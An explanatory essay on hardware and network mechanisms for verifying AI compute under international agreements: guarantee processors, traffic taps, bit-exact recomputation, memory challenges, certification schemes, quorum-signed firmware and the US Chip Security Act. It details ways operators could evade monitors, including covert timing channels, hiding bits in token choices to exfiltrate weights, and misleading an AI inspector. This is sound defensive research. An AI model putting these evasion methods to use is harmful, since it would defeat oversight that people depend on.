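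Limits on how many accelerators can work together raise other questions. A server's main processor can identify the devices connected to it but may have no information about the rest of the network. Accelerators also break down often, so a fixed group needs some way to accept replacements without letting the owner add extra machines. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an owner could compromise a few devices and use them as a bridge between two supposedly separate groups, without having to compromise the thousands of other accelerators.

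### Which mechanisms are feasible now

Ansari's April 2026 study rates 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a stronger one isn't.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls, required reports on large training runs |
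| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Locating chips by response time, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, attestation with commercial hardware |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG certificates, proof of how a model was trained, hardware licences and off-switches, attestation that resists governments |
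| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on networking built into chips |

Ansari points out that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Those that are ready mostly help regulators monitor cooperative companies or rely on people to inspect buildings.

The ratings come from published literature, so they may miss progress inside companies or governments. Ansari marked down attestation partly because confidential computing didn't yet support work across several accelerators, but Tinfoil's platform has since run a large model on eight. The low rating for flexHEG is better supported, because a power monitor tests only one of flexHEG's possible sources of data.

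### Cost, speed and false alarms

The reports suggest that operators might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary cases, 5% if they needed the hardware to satisfy regulations, and 20% if governments or company leaders strongly supported it. These are rough guesses about what buyers would accept, and the system may cost more to build. For a $30,000 accelerator, 1–2% is $300 to $600, which would have to cover the processor, the enclosure and the extra power. A modified network card might fit that budget, but encrypting all traffic to the accelerator's memory probably wouldn't.

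Ansari objects that nobody has published an estimate of how much an accelerator would slow down if a guarantee processor handled everything going in and out. Petrie and Aarne would reply that the processor could instead read samples from a buffer while ordinary network circuits move the data. If encrypting everything is too slow, the sender could attach a genuine signature to randomly chosen blocks and a dummy signature to the rest, so an attacker wouldn't know which blocks were safe to alter. This takes much less computation, but the data is no longer secret and some alterations would go unnoticed. The slowdown will remain unknown until somebody tests a prototype on a real training run.

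False alarms could be more disruptive than the slowdown. According to Ansari, software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to deceive it. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of harmless jobs, a data centre running 1,000 harmless jobs a day would have to explain 50 of them, and some explanations might reveal trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could instead write a small, harmless program that triggers the same alarm. This might work for occasional errors, but not for 50 a day. Checking declared operations should produce fewer false alarms than guessing from patterns, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne want researchers to concentrate on it.

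The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the device is allowed to do. If it only issues certificates, a person can take a few days to review a mistaken one, but if it can also block computation, a mistake could stop a training run on tens of thousands of accelerators. This is a good reason to begin with certificates and add enforcement only after the checks have worked reliably for a long time.

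### Dependence on chip makers

Outsiders can design a guarantee processor, but they can't build it into an Nvidia accelerator or sign new Nvidia firmware. Even a replacement network card requires cooperation from the companies that run the data centres. Ansari adds that governments can impose such hardware only while a few manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips. If China develops a competitive chip industry, rules that bind Nvidia and TSMC will cover a shrinking share of the world's AI hardware.

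Because the interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, two countries could put the same open guarantee processor beside chips from their own industries without revealing those chips' designs. This would reduce each side's need to trust the other's chip makers, but each government would still have to agree to the arrangement and let the other confirm that the processor was installed.

Petrie and colleagues hoped that companies would develop much of the technology for other reasons, such as protecting their models from theft and complying with American export controls. They gave particular weight to a US framework of January 2025, which required strict security at some foreign data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework. Development therefore depends more on commercial demand, which gives companies little reason to pay for checks on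 their own conduct.

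## Verifying AI computation without a chip both sides trust

Two rival governments could share a guarantee processor only if both accepted the same chip, and perhaps no chip would satisfy both. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya points out that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals would both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya instead proposes arranging the data centre so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Each side supplies its own devices, both sets of devices do the same job, and no result leaves the building until their outputs match.

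What belongs in a trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the claim it supports, so the two sides can have different TCBs. The prover relies on devices it made for assurance that no secrets leak, and the verifier relies on devices it made for assurance that the rules are followed. They share only enclosures and simple optical parts, which contain no logic and which inspectors from both sides can examine. The drawback is that both claims also depend on guards, cameras and inspections.

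The paper is a draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. Cankaya favours parts already on sale, which data centres could install within weeks or months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, where Cankaya works, sees a significant chance of smarter-than-human AI before 2030, which helps explain the preference for parts that can be installed quickly.

### An opponent who wants to stay hidden

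Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all its companies, and the verifier is another such alliance, which would like to steal the prover's weights. But both want to remain in the agreement, so any cheating has to stay hidden. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose 50 times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 2% should deter it.

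This makes the verifier's job much easier, because it can check a small random sample. Like tamper-evident seals, sampling doesn't help against a state that openly leaves the agreement.

### Copying the traffic

Suppose the data centre whose operator claims to serve only model M, behind safety filter F, consists of pods of a few hundred accelerators. The accelerators in a pod exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, but users' requests and M's answers enter and leave through an ordinary network link. A network tap copies everything that crosses this link. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps, and Deutsche Börse's system in Frankfurt has 60.

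The verifier's tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. It runs on fixed circuits without software and doesn't interpret the contents. The prover stores the traffic and keeps a manifest listing which hashes cover which requests, answers and files. The hashes commit the prover to this record, so it can't secretly change the stored traffic later.

The prover has good reason to fear a rival's tap that reads its customers' messages. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record, so it would detect any extra data. The tap might still send secrets by varying the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and then back into light, sent at regular or random times. A second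 splitter gives a copy of this retransmitted light to the verifier's device, which can check that the prover didn't alter the hashes.

The verifier mainly fears that data will bypass the tap, perhaps by radio or along the power cables. Inspectors check the cabling, filters block signals on the power lines, and sensors monitor for suspicious transmissions. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry roughly 60 tokens of text per second. These defences should therefore prevent the theft of a large model more reliably than they prevent small-scale secret use.

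The prover could also hide data in the timing or headers of its network packets. A device called an active warden can remove such signals by rewriting the headers and evening out the timing. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch, but Cankaya reports that nobody has yet built the version a treaty would probably need, with the logic wired into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA).

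### Checking a random sample

The verifier chooses which hashes to check after the prover has committed to them, so the prover can't prepare special records for inspection. The verifier sends its choice through a one-way optical link into a sealed auditing environment inside the prover's building. The prover watches the link for any signal coming back out.

The prover must then supply the traffic behind the chosen hashes. If anything is missing or has the wrong hash, the prover fails the check. Otherwise, at least three small computer clusters repeat the work, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. For a request to M, each cluster passes the request through F, runs M, and compares the result with the recorded answer. The comparison would fail if the recorded answer came from a different model or if F should have blocked the request.

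Running M requires fast accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to trust completely. Each cluster therefore has a small trusted processor, which Cankaya calls the instructor, and an untrusted accelerator, the executor. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so the executor can't copy it. An executor with a hidden circuit could still make the same deliberate error as the prover's chips, which is one reason for the three clusters to use hardware from different suppliers.

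This is the most dangerous stage for the prover, because the verifier's machines handle its weights and customers' messages in readable form. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. Preventing leaks means isolating the clusters and guarding them extremely closely, which is practical because they might fill only three server racks. No confidential data leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

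### Disclosing the result

The clusters compare their verdicts before releasing anything. If they found no violation, they might disclose only the hashes they checked. If they found one, they would add a pointer to the suspicious records, but not their contents.

The verifier may fear that the prover will use its cluster to block an embarrassing verdict. A disagreement between the clusters does block disclosure, but it also triggers an investigation. The prover may worry that the verifier could make its cluster disagree on purpose to send a signal. Each deliberate failure can reveal one bit, such as whether the prover is working on a certain project. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of failures and treat a higher number as suspicious.

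It is unclear how the two governments would investigate a mismatch. Mismatches can occur without cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and software can misjudge an unusual case. If every mismatch counted as a violation, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement, but if the rules were too lenient, a government that cheated could blame its equipment. Cankaya wants the two governments to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks, but leaves the details open.

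Checking some rules also requires judging what a text means. For example, to tell whether somebody used M for fraud, the clusters might run an AI inspector that reads the conversation. The conversation could mislead the inspector, as in *Auditor in a Box*, and Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an unsolved problem.

### Why repeated calculations disagree

Recomputation is easiest to use when an honest repeat gives exactly the same result, but repeated AI calculations often differ. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

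Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together). The order can change which token a model chooses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

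A dishonest operator can exploit this uncertainty. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding could explain either choice, so a server can send a hidden bit by which one it picks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker could smuggle out a model's weights this way and how recomputation could limit the leak.

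In *DiFR*, the verifier accepts small differences between the operator's tokens and its own, unless there are too many. Both use the same random seed when choosing tokens, so more than 98% of their tokens match. The verifier then measures how far the rest are from its own choices. Using at most 300 tokens, this method scored above 0.999 at detecting a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A variant that instead compares compressed summaries of the model's internal numbers needed only two tokens, but it can't check whether the operator chose the tokens honestly.

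Karvonen and colleagues allowed a 1% false alarm rate in their tests. At that rate, 3,200 tests a day would produce about 32 false accusations against an honest operator, so a treaty would need longer samples or a stricter threshold. The basic method also missed some small changes to a 30-billion-parameter model when honest operators used different kinds of accelerator. One was a slight increase in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Matching the verifier's hardware to the operator's solved this.

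### Repeating a calculation exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness in AI computation comes from missing information about how it was run. Repeated runs on Nvidia accelerators gave identical results when the type of chip, the software, the model's number format, the division of work between chips and the batch size all stayed the same, except in a few programs that added numbers in whatever order they arrived. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that repeated runs also matched in models that turn text into lists of numbers, but that changing the batch size or processor altered the results slightly.

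Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is serving users, so recording it adds one number per step. Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces the accelerators' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one block of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. Results from different makers' chips are usually hard to compare, but this program lets the verifier repeat the work on another maker's hardware and still demand an exact match.

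That result covers one small model on Nvidia chips. The program doesn't yet handle models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as most leading models do. It doesn't handle training either, where numbers are more often added in an unpredictable order.

Even exact results can fail to expose undeclared work. If an operator adds a secret request to a batch of declared ones, the extra request may change the rounding of the declared answers, which would reveal the false batch size. But Cankaya found that for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt, so the secret request would leave no trace at that stage. Some developers now write software that removes the effect of batch size. This makes recomputation easier but also removes the evidence of secret requests, so Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software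 whose rounding depends on batch size.

### How much a sample can catch

If 0.1% of an operator's records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya's example checks them in 50 batches of 64 requests, but the chance would fall to about 5% if the operator put all its false records in the same batches. The verifier can avoid this by drawing each request from a different batch, since the contents of the other requests in a batch don't affect the rounding.

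Recomputing 3,200 requests of average length would take about three modern server processors running all day, not counting the extra work of imitating an accelerator's rounding, which Cankaya expects to multiply the number by at least ten. For ten times as many requests, each about 17 times longer, the same calculation gives at least 2,750 processors. That is more than the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's main text, but still small compared with a large data centre.

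Sampling works better against persistent cheating than against a single serious misuse. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, handles about two trillion tokens a day, or roughly 330 million requests of 6,000 tokens each. If 1,000 of those requests broke the rules every day, 3,200 daily checks would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one on a given day and a 97% chance over a year. A state that made only one forbidden request would almost certainly go undetected.

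Cankaya would replace the auditing environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical, because the prover's secrets would then not pass through a machine the verifier controls. Even with an older proof system, 100 accelerators in a fleet of 200,000 could generate proofs for about 11,000 requests a day to a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has shown how to reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding efficiently inside one.

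### Memory challenges

A memory challenge tests what a server holds in its memory. Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and model M occupies 600. The verifier fills the other 400 with random numbers, then asks for values from unpredictable places in both parts. If the operator has replaced a tenth of the random numbers with another model, 29 questions about the random numbers have a 95% chance of exposing the replacement.

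The operator could keep the missing numbers on another machine and fetch them when asked, so the verifier also times the replies. Reading a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two microseconds. Random delays in a well-designed connection are several times smaller than this difference, so the test should be possible. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

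Filling a whole pod's memory takes tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives takes hours. A model also needs free memory while it answers users, so a complete test interrupts the service. After the test, the operator could load a different model, and the verifier would have to rely on the taps to detect that model's answers.

### Power monitoring

Electricity use is most helpful for finding undeclared data centres, which taps can't monitor because inspectors don't know about them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests comparing a country's declarations with data on its power grid. But governments consider detailed grid maps sensitive.

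Inside a declared building, power measurements can show roughly how hard the accelerators are working. Harack and colleagues conclude that even detailed measurements can't yet reliably identify the kind of work, whether or not the operator is trying to disguise it. They give no error rate. Ansari cites 95% accuracy for recognising AI training, but that figure came from tests in which nobody tried to disguise the work.

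More detailed power readings would also create a risk, because sampling an accelerator's power use 1,000 times a second can leak data even when confidential computing is on. Readings averaged over longer periods avoid this. They could still help compare a pod's declared work with its energy use, although hidden work amounting to 1% would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Inspecting hardware and code together

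Harack and colleagues rely more on equipment that both sides have verified. They mainly propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. The prover's own data centre would produce commitments to its work, using either confidential computing or network hardware. The prover would later send selected records to the neutral site, where approved programs would check them without revealing them to anyone.

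The two sides would verify this equipment from the bottom up:

1. They test simple devices together, or make them together in a factory that uses older technology. If one side inspected a device and then handed it over, the other could alter it during its own inspection, so both have to be present.
2. Inspectors check that the data centre contains only the agreed machines and connections. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering, and inspectors return for repairs and surprise visits.
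3. Both sides read the code, and attestation shows that the machines are running it. The verifier can keep its test questions secret so that the prover can't prepare for them.

Harack and colleagues would also publish much of the design and offer rewards for finding flaws. This process works for simple devices, but they accept that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The neutral site would still need such chips to run large models. They suggest that if no single device were acceptable to both sides, independently designed devices could make the same commitments. This is close to Cankaya's approach.

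### Where to draw the boundary

A verifier also has to decide how much equipment to put inside each monitored boundary. Harack and colleagues consider several sizes.

| Boundary | What the verifier can monitor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Everything the chip exchanges with other chips | Large models use many chips, which exchange too much data to record |
| A rack or pod | Requests, answers and files for a complete model | An inspector may have to attend every repair |
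| A shipping container | A small sealed data centre whose location stays secret | Repairs may require a trip back to the inspection site |
| A building | All traffic with the outside world | The traffic alone doesn't show what the machines inside are doing |

A pod seems to be the best size of boundary for checking a service such as M, because its external traffic is small and easy to interpret. If training spreads over many pods, the verifier would need either a larger boundary or taps on the much faster links between pods. Boundaries can also be nested, so an operator smuggling data out would have to get past a pod's tap and then the building's.

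The container is for armed forces that would accept checks on their AI but won't reveal its location. It would keep sending evidence over the military's own network. Harack and colleagues point out that a rival could locate each container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting exactly when the container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but Harack and colleagues call the whole proposal speculative.

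### Comparison with trusted chips

| | Trusted chips | Taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Confidential computing is on sale, but enforcement hardware that resists its owner is still at the research stage | Many parts are on sale, but nobody has built the complete system |
| Cost | A few percent of speed for ordinary confidential computing, and unknown for guarantee processors | Cankaya's target is below 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, ideally below 1% |
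| Secrecy | The verifier needn't handle the prover's data, but a flaw in the chip could expose it | Machines that the verifier controls read samples of the prover's data |
| What can remain undetected | Forged reports from a compromised chip, and chips that nobody declared | Rare violations, small hidden channels, and buildings that nobody declared |

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install equipment outside the chips after perhaps several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to become widespread. Several months looks optimistic for Cankaya's complete system, because the auditing environment, active warden and memory probes all need further development. It is more believable for a trial with basic taps on a few pods.

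The cost figures for taps are also targets rather than measurements, and guards and inspectors could be expensive. Cankaya doesn't yet know how much of the traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre is unrelated to AI. A lot of unrelated traffic would make the tap more expensive, and the prover would have to explain all of it.

The main advantage of taps is that they cover everything a pod sends out, including output from programs the operator didn't mention, while attestation covers only the software that produces the report. In the earlier example, the 1% of accelerators that the operator hid could still compute, but their results would have to leave through a tap or a hidden channel. Taps therefore give more complete coverage than attestation, provided that inspectors have found every building.

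AI agents that use the internet are a problem for this approach. A tap can record the web pages that an agent receives, so the auditors can repeat what the model did with them. But they can't check what an outside website did with the agent's messages, and the website might be another AI system working for the same operator. Harack and colleagues think outside tools may raise problems that nobody can solve.

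Attested chips are the better choice for a company that wants to reassure its customers, because they are available now and don't require a rival's equipment in the building. Taps and recomputation look more promising between hostile states, since neither government has to trust the other's chip makers. Harack and colleagues suggest using both where possible, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat two systems that rely on different hardware.

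## Who certifies the base and who can change its rules

Rival governments could share a machine that works exactly as designed and still fight over who controls it. Someone has to approve its design, sign its software updates, and decide which rules it enforces. Engineers can't remove these powers, but they can divide them among several parties and make it obvious when someone uses them.

### What a Common Criteria certificate means

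The Common Criteria is the main international scheme for approving security products. American, Canadian and European agencies created it in the 1990s to replace the Orange Book and similar national standards. An evaluation usually goes like this:

1. The maker writes a document called a security target. It identifies the exact version of the product, lists the threats the product should withstand, and sets out what the maker assumes about its surroundings.
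2. The maker hires a licensed laboratory and gives it the product and the design documents.
3. The laboratory checks the documents, repeats some of the maker's tests and tries to break in.
4. A national certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

Many certificates give an assurance level from 1 to 7. At level 1, the laboratory does little more than test whether the product behaves as its documents describe. At level 4, it also studies source code or circuit designs, and at level 7, the maker must supply a formal mathematical description of the design. A higher level means the laboratory examined more evidence, but people often take it to mean the product is more secure.

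Microsoft's Windows 2000 got a level 4 certificate in 2002. Its security target followed a government template for systems whose users are not hostile and whose managers are competent. The certificate was accurate, but it didn't cover the attackers most buyers worried about, and Microsoft kept having to repair serious flaws afterwards. Similarly, an AI company could get a level 4 certificate for servers that run only model M, behind filter F, with a security target that assumes the data centre's staff are honest. That certificate would be useless to a foreign verifier, who wants to know what happens if the staff are dishonest.

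A certificate also applies to only one version of a product. The scheme has a shorter procedure for small changes, but the laboratory doesn't examine the patched version as thoroughly as the original. This works much better for a smart card that never changes than for a server whose kernel gets a patch every few weeks. About thirty countries, not including China, recognise one another's certificates, but recognition is automatic only at the lower levels.

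### How secrecy earns points

Critics complain that the scheme rewards secret designs because of how laboratories score attacks. The Common Criteria evaluation manual assigns points for the time, skill, equipment, access and knowledge of the design that an attack requires. The more points the easiest successful attack scores, the better the product's rating.

Suppose two chips have identical circuits with the same weakness. One maker has published its design, while the other has shown the relevant details to only a few employees.

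| What the attack requires | Published design | Secret design |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a month of work | 4 | 4 |
| One expert | 6 | 6 |
| Specialised equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Easy access to the product | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 11 |
| **Total** | **15** | **26** |

A product whose easiest attack scores 15 counts as resistant to attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability. At 25 or more, it counts as resistant to "high" ability, the top grade. The secret chip therefore moves up two grades without any improvement to its circuits. (Laboratories use a separate table for smart cards and similar chips, with different numbers, but it also gives points for secrecy.)

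The scoring has some basis, because an attacker without the design has more work to do. But the extra 11 points stop being valid for every chip in the field once one employee leaks the documents, and they are never valid against a government whose own industry designed the chip. A scheme for AI governance should probably score every chip as if the attacker already had its design.

The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient. The national certification body is supposed to prevent this, but a rival state may not trust that body either.

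### A proposed international certifier

The Trustless Computing Certification Body Initiative, from the association behind Guerreschi's 2015 reply on AI security, proposes that governments create their own certifier. This intergovernmental organisation would set standards for secure diplomatic communications and for the control systems of advanced AI. Those control systems would handle tasks such as access, security monitoring and firmware updates.

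The initiative keeps Guerreschi's demands that designs be open and that expert review increase in proportion to a system's complexity. These requirements would address some of the weaknesses of the Common Criteria. Many countries would help set the standards, so that no single power controlled them. Founding members would pay an average of 2 million Swiss francs each.

The initiative regards the United States, China and Israel as the cyber superpowers, and it puts their applications on hold until all three have applied. This prevents one of them from dominating the organisation early on. It also lets any one of the three keep the other two out forever by not applying, and the United States and China develop most of the AI systems that such a body would need to cover.

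The initiative also requires that authorities be able to get lawful access to protected data through an in-person procedure, on the grounds that selling such secure devices without one would endanger public safety. Cryptographers have long objected that any such mechanism gives attackers another target. Parties to a treaty would also have to agree whose courts could authorize access, since one state's lawful access may look like espionage to another.

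The only evidence of the initiative's progress is its own account. In October 2024 it reported that nine states and three intergovernmental organisations were interested in joining, and that officials from six states had taken part in its events. Expressing interest does not commit a state to joining, and the initiative says it changed direction in 2023 partly because states were hesitant about secure communications. It has built a proof-of-concept mobile device that it describes as compliant with the body's standards, but no independent certifier could have confirmed this because the body was still a proposal. The initiative reported no working control system for AI and no certified product.

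### Four signatures out of five

Approving a design isn't enough if someone can later replace its firmware. The flexHEG proposal would put a small guarantee processor beside each AI chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, but they don't settle who should have it.

Suppose five states each hold a signing key. Two are rivals, each with one close ally in the group, and the fifth is neutral. Every guarantee processor stores the five public keys and installs an update only if at least four states have signed the update's hash. Before a state signs, its engineers read the source code and build the update themselves. If they skip this, four signatures may show only that four governments trusted the same developer.

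With this threshold, neither rival can change the rules without a signature from the other's side, because only three signatures are left if a rival and its ally both refuse. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, under the illustrative assumption that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and each state has a 5% chance of being unable to sign in an emergency.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block an update | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that too few states can sign |
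|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 in 860 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 in 33,000 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 in 3.2 million | 22.6% |

The theft figures are much too optimistic if all five states keep their keys in the same model of secure device, because one flaw could then expose every key.

Four of the five states must sign a new version, so one state cannot block it but two can. If the chips, like those with expiring licences, stop working unless they get an update every three months or so, any two states could shut down every chip in the system by refusing to sign anything for that long. If the chips instead keep running the old version, the same two states could keep a known flaw in place indefinitely.

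One compromise is to require fewer signatures for renewals than for changes. Two might be enough to keep the current version running for another three months, while a new version would still need four. Each rival could then keep the chips running with its ally's help, but neither could change anything alone. The renewal interval also needs protection, because Petrie and colleagues want it to be adjustable, and anyone who could shorten it from three months to a day would come close to being able to shut the chips down.

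A thief who copies one state's key still needs three more signatures to reach the required four. The victim has the original, so all five states can sign an update that replaces the stolen key. Until the chips install that update, three dishonest states could use the stolen key to produce the fourth signature. Losing the only copy of a key is worse, because the other four states must then agree unanimously to replace it. If two states lose their only copies, the remaining three can never approve another update. Each state therefore needs a backup, but the backup can also be stolen.

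Urgent repairs strain the rule most. If someone publishes a way to extract keys from guarantee processors, every day of review helps attackers. A state that has been secretly using the flaw also has a reason to delay its review of the patch. The five could agree in advance that three signatures are enough for a temporary patch that expires after two weeks unless a fourth state signs.

But a guarantee processor can't distinguish a repair from a change of rules, since both arrive as new code. Under the emergency procedure, one rival, its ally and the neutral state could impose a rule on the other rival for two weeks. They could do this repeatedly unless the hardware limited how often the procedure could run. Any such limit might delay a real repair, and I don't see a version of the rule that avoids both problems.

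### Hardware that obeys somebody else

Many people distrust hardware that resists its owner because companies have mostly used it to protect their own interests. Film studios, for example, required personal computers to have Intel's SGX to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. When Intel dropped SGX from its newer PC processors, people who upgraded could no longer play discs they had paid for. With some exceptions, American law also prohibits breaking this kind of protection, even on a machine you own.

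Sony's 2010 firmware update for the PlayStation 3 shows the power that comes with signing updates. Sony had sold the console with a feature that let owners install Linux, and the update removed it. Owners could refuse the update, but they then lost access to Sony's online games. The update's signature was genuine and the console worked as designed, but owners disputed who had the right to sign.

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed owner override, which would let a computer's owner make it produce a false attestation. Websites and software companies could then no longer use attestation to dictate which programs people ran. This would work well for a home computer, but it would make attestation worthless for AI governance. Critics of trusted computing object to the owner's inability to falsify an attestation, which is the same property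 a treaty inspector needs, so a better design won't settle the disagreement. The important question is which machines the system covers, since it seems much easier to justify for a data centre with 10,000 accelerators than for a laptop.

Critics can reply that coverage tends to spread and that one update could change what the hardware does. A guarantee processor that reads everything an accelerator receives, in order to count its operations, could be updated to search users' conversations for political opinions without anyone touching the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that destroys a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. However, an expired licence or a missed update could still stop the chip from working.

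A bad rule could also last a very long time. Suppose the five states cap the size of training runs at a level that two of them have already secretly exceeded. Those two can block repeal, however strongly the other three object. A rule that expired unless four states renewed it would avoid this, but then any two states could end a good rule by not renewing it. Every quorum system has a default that holds when too few states agree, and the states negotiating the system will know which default suits them.

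### How far the replies go

Supporters of such hardware have three main replies to these fears. One is that open designs let anyone look for hidden surveillance or a secret off-switch. This helps if the finished chip matches the design, but it doesn't prevent unwelcome functions that the states have openly agreed to include.

Another option is to limit future rules in advance. The guarantee processor might accept only rules about numbers of operations, group sizes and hashes of weights, with no way to express a rule about the content of a conversation. That would be a real protection, but if ordinary updates can change the code that enforces the limit, four signers can remove it. If they can't, nobody can correct mistakes in the limit, which is the same problem Dalrymple's original flexHEG would have had.

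The mildest design only issues certificates, which the owner may withhold. The owner stays in control of the machine, and outsiders can't switch it off. I think this is the strongest of the replies, though it protects owners less than it seems to. Once most AI companies publish certificates, customers and regulators will draw conclusions about any company that doesn't, and a government can make publication a condition of doing business. But the government would have to do this openly, by law or contract, which gives courts and voters some chance to object.

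### The US Chip Security Act

In the United States, the debate has focused on where chips are rather than what they compute. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers often buy AI chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) to make this harder. The bill also suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments to foreign buyers under more flexible controls.

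The Chip Security Act alarmed parts of the industry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that compulsory tracking could weaken the chips' security. An early version of the bill would also have required the government to study mechanisms that verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off.

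The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the Act could become law, as it has done with the annual bill every year for more than half a century.

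The final wording may differ from earlier drafts, although Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version in June. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. Commerce could choose from several kinds:

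- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- any other method that gives Commerce enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

The bill's "attestations" are legal declarations, not cryptographic reports signed by a chip, so Commerce could carry out the law without any new security hardware. Huizenga's text also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, and it lets the department waive the requirements if they would burden American competitiveness too heavily.

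FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, described the committee version as ensuring that the required mechanisms don't affect what chips can do. Huizenga's June text is weaker on off-switches. It says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, but it doesn't forbid Commerce to require either. A future administration might therefore try to require them under the broader power to order "enhanced" mechanisms.

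Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains of the opposite, that the bill is too slow and too weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year, and that improved ones might not become mandatory for about four years. The bill also requires only "periodic" audits. An operator that knows the audit date can bring missing chips back for the day, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. This criticism seems right, and the problem would be easy to fix in the regulations.

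In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected Commerce to need ten more full-time staff and $12 million up to 2031 for the work. Ten people can process licences and reports, but they can't regularly inspect data centres around the world, so Commerce would have to rely heavily on companies.

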